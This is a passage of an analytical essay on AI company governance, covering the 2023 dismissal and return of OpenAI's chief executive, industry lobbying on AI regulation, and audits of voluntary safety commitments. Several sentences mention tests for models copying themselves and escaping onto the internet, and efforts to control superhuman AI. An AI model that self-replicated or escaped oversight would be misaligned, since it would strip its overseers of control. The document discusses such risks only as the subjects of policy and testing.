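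The complaint about ChatGPT is better established but less serious. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had no warning of the November 2022 launch and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Zilis backed her account under oath, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Both were directors at the time and had little reason to coordinate their stories. OpenAI's later directors have replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that was already available. That is a fair explanation of why nobody thought to tell the board, but it also suggests that management didn't routinely keep the board informed.

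Toner also complained that Altman did not tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) noted that Altman had given up control of the fund the month before she spoke. His ownership was a matter of record, but the claim that he didn't disclose it to the board rests mainly on Toner's word, which board minutes should be able to confirm or refute. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in Altman's name temporarily, for speed, and that he had no financial interest in it. If so, he may have thought there was nothing to disclose. But directors need to know about such an arrangement, even an innocent one, to decide whether a colleague is independent.

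Altman's wording about his own stake also needs careful reading. He has repeatedly said that he has no direct equity in OpenAI, and he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, as reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). His statement is true, but a listener who misses the word "direct" could think he has no stake at all.

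The remaining complaints were that Altman told different people different things. Murati testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive with her. Sutskever said Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Both accounts are first-hand. Altman may have been lying, but he may also have been avoiding arguments by telling people what they wanted to hear, or have changed his mind between meetings.

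In another example, Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's conditions, which included putting Amodei in charge of all research and firing Brockman. Sutskever thought the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

Much of the rest was hearsay. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him this too, and he said that checking with Brockman "didn't occur to me".

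Many small pieces of evidence make a strong case only if they are independent, and most of the evidence in the memo came through Murati. If she was unfair to Altman or had chosen her screenshots badly, much of the memo would be unreliable. Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said he had learned no facts that changed his view.

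The directors had evidence beyond what Murati supplied, because they knew what Altman had told them and when. Toner described the grounds for removal as "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. In her 2024 podcast interview, she accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes "outright lying". *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* treats these accusations as one claim, but they are better taken separately. There is strong evidence that Altman kept the board poorly informed, but the evidence that he lied is weaker because it depends on a few conversations and on what he believed at the time. A board can properly dismiss a chief executive for keeping it poorly informed, even if he did not lie.

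### Five days in November

Altman was in Las Vegas to watch a Formula 1 race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Hao's *Empire of AI*, as retold in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

OpenAI (2023) then announced that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors made Murati interim chief executive and expected a "seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive, but he resigned.

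In the same announcement that faulted Altman's candour, the directors gave a rather flattering account of their own work by calling it "deliberative". Sutskever had suggested in the memo that they might talk to particular members of staff, but he knew of no discussion about doing so. He testified that the process was rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

McCauley testified that over the weekend the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her reply is defensible as a statement about a charity's duties, because the directors owed their loyalty to the mission and not to the company's survival.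 It was also a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs depended on the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think she was right that weekend.

The day after the dismissal, the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Looking for a new owner so soon suggests that the directors had not planned much beyond the announcement.

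Murati soon moved to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late on Sunday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. On Monday some 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman, and Shear called the outcome the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved", according to Fortune (2023). D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor as chair and the economist Larry Summers. Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024.

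### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

The board had the power to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. OpenAI's value lay largely in several hundred employees who could resign at any time, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had extensive rights to its technology. The board had approved a $10 billion deal in 2023 that widened those rights. If the staff had moved, Microsoft could have rebuilt much of OpenAI without buying it, leaving the nonprofit with full legal control of what remained.

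Employees also had money at stake. They expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares worth far less. Toner gave this as one reason for the staff's revolt in the interview that Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* published in full. She added that others loved their team or their work, and that people were afraid to go against Altman. It is hard to know how much each of these reasons mattered. Nearly all employees signed the letter, so a signature reveals very little about what an employee thought of Altman's honesty.

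Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, was the first to sign the letter demanding Altman's return. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed it and publicly regretted his part in the removal. He later testified that he had signed to try to save the company, and he still stood by the memo's account of Altman's conduct. He denied worrying that weekend about his large equity stake, which was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

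Toner said in 2024 that two executives had come to the board in October 2023 with screenshots and did not believe Altman would change, Gizmodo reported. She did not name them, but Murati was presumably one. Yet Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and had feared the company "completely blowing up". Both accounts can be true, since people often complain about a boss they want to keep. The directors seem to have taken her complaints as support for dismissing him, and they should have asked her directly whether she supported it before making her his replacement.

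Perhaps the directors' worst mistake was giving no examples to support the single accusation in their public statement. Employees who asked for more got little. Meyer thought at the time that "a bunch of clumsy amateurs" seemed to have wronged Altman for no good reason. The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati, since publishing the best evidence would have pointed to her. But they could have described the ChatGPT launch or the startup fund without exposing anyone. Toner did so six months later, too late to affect the outcome.

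Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees "to feel strongly either way". He had worked with them for eight years, so the outside directors were unlikely to predict their reaction any better.

### The WilmerHale review and Altman's answers

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to review the events and hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report itself.

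WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, and that its public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. The firm concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

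These findings support the old board more than OpenAI's use of them suggests. Few kinds of conduct short of crime would *oblige* a board to dismiss someone, so finding that Altman's conduct did not does little to vindicate him. When Toner spoke out in May 2024, OpenAI replied that the review had found the board did not act out of concern about product safety. But her main complaint was that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. Directors can think a product is safe and still object to being misled about how the company checked it.

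The published findings also don't address whether any particular statement by Altman was true. For example, they leave out whether he told the board that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review and, if so, whether he was right. The lawyers had the documents and witnesses to find out, but without the report outsiders can't tell whether they did. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that he had lied would have been awkward for them. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence, though he said he was too far removed to judge the investigation. Publishing the findings on each complaint, with names removed, would have done more for Altman's reputation than a declaration of "full confidence".

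In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that senior leaders had told them of a "toxic culture of lying", as Business Insider reported. Taylor and Summers, both later directors, replied in the same magazine that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman highly forthcoming and collegial with his managers. Their account deserves weight because it is first-hand, while the "toxic culture" claim is second-hand. But it covers a different period, when Altman knew that people were watching him closely, so it can't settle what he told the earlier directors.

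At the trial in May 2026, Altman denied deceiving the board and attributed the disputes to misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said, "I believe so." When Musk's lawyer suggested that business associates had called him a liar, he said he had heard people say that. In March 2024, he had admitted that he should have handled a conflict with a former board member with "more grace and care". Misunderstandings could explain several of the complaints, particularly those about conflicting messages to executives. They are a less convincing explanation for the complaint that he told the directors nothing about the ChatGPT launch.

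### What a board needs

The answers to many of these questions were inside the company, but the directors had no routine way of getting them. They relied on Altman for information until they stopped trusting him, and then largely on Sutskever and Murati. A board that regularly meets senior staff without the chief executive, and can get documents directly from the safety panel, doesn't have to choose whom to believe. Interviewing executives every quarter also avoids the problem that drove Sutskever to secrecy, because another round of interviews wouldn't make the chief executive suspicious.

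Directors also need important answers in writing. When a chief executive tells a board that a model needs no safety review, the minutes should record the statement, its basis and the name of the person who gave the clearance, so that somebody can check them later. Without a record, the directors have only their memories, which the chief executive can dispute in good faith or bad. Disappearing messages may protect a source for a few days, but a board should keep a secure copy of anything it intends to act on. Musk's lawyers could question Sutskever about his memo two years later only because copies had survived.

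Kwon's part in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute shows why the board needs its own lawyers. A company's lawyers usually work under its chief executive, and here a senior legal figure was also a potential witness. The old board had some outside advisers, but it did not have independent counsel investigate before the vote and give Altman a chance to answer each complaint. The directors could have put him on leave during such an investigation. That would have alarmed staff and investors too, but the board would have been asking them to wait for an answer rather than accept one without reasons.

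OpenAI's new directors strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, created more board committees and set up an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline lets employees report a problem without secretly gathering screenshots. But it still depends on someone deciding to call, whereas directors with access to records can look for problems themselves.

The directors should also have planned for the week after the dismissal. Before announcing it, they needed a successor who agreed with the decision, an explanation they could give employees, and some idea of what would happen to the share sale. They also needed to know what Microsoft would do. Telling Microsoft in advance would have risked a leak, but they could at least have prepared for the real possibility that it would side with Altman.

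Even a well-prepared board might have lost, because employees could still have left and Microsoft would still have had the money and computers to take them on. Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal, but concluded from it that AI companies cannot govern themselves and need outside regulation.

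## 2023 to 2025: Public support for regulation and private lobbying

Altman had asked for outside regulation too, six months before Toner, McCauley and their colleagues fired him. Over the next two years, lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington gave him and his rivals several chances to support binding rules.

### Altman's proposal to the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee, where Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Before release, models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet. Independent experts would then audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the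 agency alone.

This was a demanding proposal, and IBM's witness opposed creating an agency at all. But Altman told another senator that he meant the licences for models approaching AGI, not for what models could do at the time. He also wanted to spare small companies, researchers and open-source developers by setting a threshold based on computing power or, as he preferred, on capabilities such as helping to create new biological agents.

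Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That'll Totally Work* (2023) criticized the proposal, arguing that technology executives had learned to promote the regulation they preferred instead of opposing all of it. Licensing can also protect established companies from new ones, which is one way rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, a problem known as regulatory capture. Altman's exemption partly reduces that risk, but it would not help a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI.

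### What OpenAI asked the EU to change

Five weeks later, TIME published documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests (Perrigo, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023). The documents concerned the draft EU AI Act, which would put strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high-risk" AI systems. In June 2022, OpenAI staff told Commission officials they worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper asking for changes to the draft.

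OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It wanted to scrap an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its output could pass for human work. It sought exceptions in employment and education for uses such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would check. It also wanted companies to be able to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

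OpenAI got much of this in the text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023, which TIME called final, although another round of negotiations was still to come. The text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Providers of "foundation models" instead had a smaller set of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained the models on copyrighted material. OpenAI said it supported the new category. The text also no longer included the amendment about human-looking output. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter requirements on providers of general-purpose AI, so it is hard to tell how much difference OpenAI's white paper made.

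The contradiction with Altman's testimony is weaker than TIME's headline suggests. OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before he testified, and the two positions are fairly consistent, since both would have exempted existing models from the strictest rules. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed substantially since then.

Leufer's stronger criticism was that OpenAI boasted to officials about its safety measures but resisted proposals to make them the legal minimum. A Commission source also told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff had not explained at the June meeting what good regulation would look like. In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

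### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4. Musk signed it. X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023, according to Nevada's business register (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reports that the filing listed Musk as sole director and Jared Birchall, who manages his wealth, as secretary.

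The letter is dated 22 March, so Musk had owned a new AI company for about two weeks when he asked others to pause. The state record shows that the company was incorporated before he signed, although Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the Musk trial for The Verge, put the signature first.

In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that a pause would have stalled OpenAI while Musk caught up. It called xAI's incorporation "clandestine" and noted that he announced the company only on 12 July. "Clandestine" is a little strong, since the incorporation was in a public register and someone had printed the entry by 14 April. OpenAI also complained that Musk's lawyer demanded its internal documents that spring without disclosing that Musk was building a competitor. By OpenAI's own dates, Musk's side got access around the beginning of May, when xAI's registration was already public.

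Musk has given two explanations for signing the pause letter. In June 2023 he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted his view on record, according to Mollman's *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (2023). When OpenAI's lawyer asked at the 2026 trial why he had not disclosed xAI, he said the letter was "just an open, non-binding letter". Neither explanation addresses why he did not disclose xAI.

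Musk has a better defence in the letter's terms. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause applied to training models larger than GPT-4, not to all AI research. A company with no model could hardly violate such a pause. xAI launched its first model, Grok, about seven months after the letter, and by xAI's own account it was weaker than GPT-4. Pixel Envy's *Grok This* concedes both points but dismisses them as pedantic.

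Musk may also have wanted a pause, expected not to get one, and prepared to compete, so the dates do not prove that he was insincere. But he signed as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, and readers weighing his signature would have wanted to know that he was about to compete with the company the pause would affect most. According to Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues (2026), the trial judge found it "ironic" that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks his lawyer was describing.

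### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. Developers would have had to test these systems before release for catastrophic risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and be able to shut them down (Maginative, *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*). In their *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. In this respect, it was milder than what Altman had proposed to the Senate.

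OpenAI opposed SB 1047 anyway, in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August that said it had been clear about its support for federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that only a clear federal framework would preserve America's lead over China (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Wiener replied the same day that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, which he described as asking AI companies to carry out safety evaluations they had already publicly promised (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024).

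Wiener had a good point, because OpenAI objected mainly to which government would make the rules. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers also criticised the company's position in a letter. However, Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023, so OpenAI did not invent its preference for federal rules to defeat this bill.

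Anthropic had told legislators in July that it would support the bill if they amended it. Some of its proposals would have weakened the bill considerably, since it wanted the state to penalise companies mainly after a disaster instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. Legislators adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. The letter stopped short of an endorsement, but Anthropic's position had become more favourable after legislators made many of the changes it had requested.

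Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had written in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate, but that statement is so general that opposing one bill hardly contradicts it. Meta had an obvious reason to worry about a bill requiring developers to be able to shut models down, because it let anyone download its main models at the time.

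On 26 August, Musk posted on X that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. xAI was spending enough by then that the bill would probably have covered it too, so his support is some evidence that he meant what he had said about regulation. Yet when OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the trial whether he had ever posted about AI regulation, he could not say offhand. Lopatto and Robertson noted that by the time of the trial, he and xAI were fighting a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

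Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024.

### Favouring regulation while opposing a bill

Opposing SB 1047 was not in itself hypocritical, since members of Congress who had no AI models to sell also objected to it. They acknowledged the August amendments in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

A company that says it opposes only the bill, not regulation, is more believable when it names the changes that would win its support, as Anthropic did, or backs another binding rule that would have a similar effect. OpenAI had said it wanted federal regulation, so its later requests to the federal government are the best test of its sincerity. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that AI companies work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for protection from state AI laws. Two months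 later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous".

Altman may well have changed his mind, and he did so openly. Competition with China had also become a much larger part of the debate. But the requirement he now rejected closely resembled the one he had proposed in 2023. OpenAI had cited its support for federal regulation in opposing a state law, and within a year it was asking for a voluntary federal arrangement. This is much stronger evidence of a gap than either the EU white paper or the letter to Wiener.

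### Money for candidates

AI companies and their leaders began spending heavily on elections in 2025. In August, Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million that year. The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state safety bill for frontier models.

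Leading the Future's organisers say they want one set of national rules instead of differing state laws. OpenAI says it does not fund super PACs itself. Brockman's donations are good evidence of his own priorities but weaker evidence of Altman's. Still, Brockman is OpenAI's president, and legislators considering a safety bill would notice that he was helping to pay for a campaign against someone who had sponsored one.

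Meta set up its own committees in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation matches Anthropic's public position. Months earlier, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. Amodei pointed out in reply that SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a reasonable answer about start-ups, but a company that spends $20 million to influence who writes its rules should expect people to check whom those rules help.

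### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI also used discovery in Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 1047 and then SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

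Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side soon after he sued and had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode said it received no funding from Musk.

OpenAI, as a defendant, could reasonably ask whether Musk was paying apparently independent groups. The question had some basis for the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, because Musk had given it $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI could have learned who funded Encode from Encode's financial records. Messages to legislators about a safety bill would reveal much more about a critic's strategy than about its funding. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Even if OpenAI didn't mean to intimidate anyone, a group with a handful of staff will think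 about legal bills before it criticises the company again.

### How these gaps come to light

Freedom-of-information requests can reveal what a company told officials in private, but often too late to matter. OpenAI sent its white paper in September 2022, and TIME published it six days after the Parliament had voted. The requests also work only on public bodies covered by the law, and the US Congress has exempted itself. In Ireland, The Currency (2025) used such requests to learn that OpenAI representatives had met officials at an industry dinner in Galway and again at a formal meeting in October 2024. OpenAI wanted to make the case for its technology and understand how Ireland would enforce the AI Act.

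Lobbying registers are available sooner but are less informative. In the United States, federal lobbyists report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they discussed, but they do not have to say which side they took. Letters to legislators are much better evidence, although they do not record what lobbyists said in meetings. They are signed and dated, and they state a position that anyone can compare with the leader's speeches.

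Super PACs must name their donors in election filings, though the filings sometimes come months after the money arrives. A nonprofit such as Public First Action generally does not have to name its donors. The public knows about the $20 million because Anthropic announced it.

Legislators could publish every amendment a company proposes as soon as they receive it. If the EU institutions had done that in September 2022, members of the European Parliament and the public could have read OpenAI's requests nine months before the vote.

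## 2023 to early 2026: Safety promises and how they were checked

While AI companies argued over which safety measures the law should require, they promised to take many of them voluntarily. Seven companies made promises to the White House in July 2023, nine more joined over the following year, and sixteen made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some companies also made individual promises about computing power, pauses in development and the protection of children. People who tried to check these promises often found the wording too vague to tell whether they had been kept.

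### Turning a promise into a test

To check a promise, an outsider needs to know who must do what, by when, and what public evidence would show that they had done it. The fourth of the eight White House commitments, on letting outsiders report flaws, specified only who must do what. Each company agreed to offer "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to people who disclosed weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or to include AI in its existing bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The commitment set no deadline, although the White House said the companies were acting immediately, and did not define what would count as proof.

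In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used two yes-or-no tests to score companies' bounty programs. A company earned one point if it had set up a bounty for finding flaws in its main AI system, let outsiders take part, and published enough for the public to judge the program. It earned another if it had extended an existing bounty to AI. Anthropic earned both points. Adobe earned only the second, for adding its image generator to an existing bounty. Salesforce earned neither because it did not specify that its bounty covered its AI systems.

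The average score on this commitment was 34.4%, which is a little unfair. The White House text requires one kind of bounty or the other, so Adobe had done everything it promised, but the rubric gave it half marks. Although carefully designed, the rubric measured a stricter promise than the one the companies had made. If either kind of bounty is enough, eight of the sixteen companies kept the promise and eight showed no evidence of keeping it.

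### How sixteen companies scored

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 such tests and applied them to all sixteen companies, which gave 480 scores. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The team used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024.

The sixteen companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Meta scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only in July 2024, at least ten months after the others. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the government. None of the sixteen earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

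Companies whose models produced neither audio nor images automatically got full marks on the commitment covering watermarks and other ways of tracing such AI-made content. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without that commitment, its score would fall to about 77%.

Scoring only public disclosures can make a company look worse than it is. The companies had never promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a company has good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its models from theft. The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, and gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was doing something else that undermined it. The researchers could not tell whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments.

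They mainly recommended that companies publicly report what they had done to meet each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. They praised an existing Anthropic web page that matched the company's actions to its commitments, though they did not endorse every claim on it.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over four years. Compute, or computing power, was probably the company's scarcest resource. The promise was far more precise than most because it specified an amount and a period.

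Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its other research, as Goldman (2024) reported. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Four days later Fortune (2024) reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20% or come close. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

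OpenAI never made clear how it would spread the computing power over the four years. One person quoted by Quartz said it could have meant 20% or 5% each year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing time by July 2023. Its pledge would come to 20 units, or five a year if divided evenly. If OpenAI's supply then grew to 300 units a year, five units would be less than 2% of the total. The *New Yorker*'s figure therefore doesn't prove a breach by itself.

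The refused requests are more damaging. OpenAI could in theory have been saving most of the computing power for later years, but it dissolved the team in the first year. In a letter to US senators that summer, it said it had committed at least 20% of its secured computing resources to "AI safety" over several years, and that it had always meant safety work across the company. But the 2023 announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI, while "AI safety" can also include stopping a chatbot from giving offensive answers, which OpenAI needed to do anyway to sell its product. On an ordinary reading of the announcement, OpenAI probably broke its promise, at least while the team existed. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and OpenAI could answer them by publishing how many chip-hours it gave to each kind of safety research.

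This case also shows the limits of Wang and colleagues' method. OpenAI rightly received a point for advancing AI safety research because it had published some, but the method could not lower the company's score for reports that it had deprived its best-known safety team of resources.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies including Google, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to assess a model's risks before deploying it. They also agreed to be open about how they did this, unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

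Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and let anyone use it for free within days. It published a model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety tests, on 16 April. Google had told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them.

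The parliamentarians' complaint was reasonable, but the breach is hard to prove. The commitments did not require a report on the day of release, and Google eventually published one. Still, a model poses the same risks whether or not its maker calls it experimental. If that label justifies delaying the report, a company can release a model to millions of people before anyone outside can read about its tests.

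xAI's case is much clearer. On 10 February 2025 it published a draft framework, which applied only to future models that it was not yet developing, and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline without any public acknowledgement, TechCrunch reported. In July it released a new model, Grok 4, with no safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. Its finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 both appeared on 20 August. By then the framework was more than three months late and people had been using Grok 4 for six weeks.

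xAI had broken a promise that named the company, the document and the date. Checking it took no inside information, only a calendar. The missed deadline doesn't show that Grok 4 was dangerous or that Hendrycks was wrong about the tests. It does mean that for six weeks the public had only his word for them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the rules for handling dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. Level 2 covered the models available at the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

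Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. It also promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of the company's directors. Anthropic envisaged substantially loosening the policy in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, but did not list ordinary competition as a reason to do so. According to a footnote, catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose them too.

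A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several small lapses, which it recorded on its policy updates page (2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in others it had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies volunteer this kind of information. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests to six months, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

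In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states this plainly, but the summary of that revision on the company's website mentions only the replacement, a general commitment to reconsider its thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its Level 3 security had to stop. It argued, perhaps rightly, that the relevant dangers did not depend much on employees stealing a model, but it eased the standard just as it had to meet it, in the month it first activated Level 3 safeguards.

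The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests could often no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

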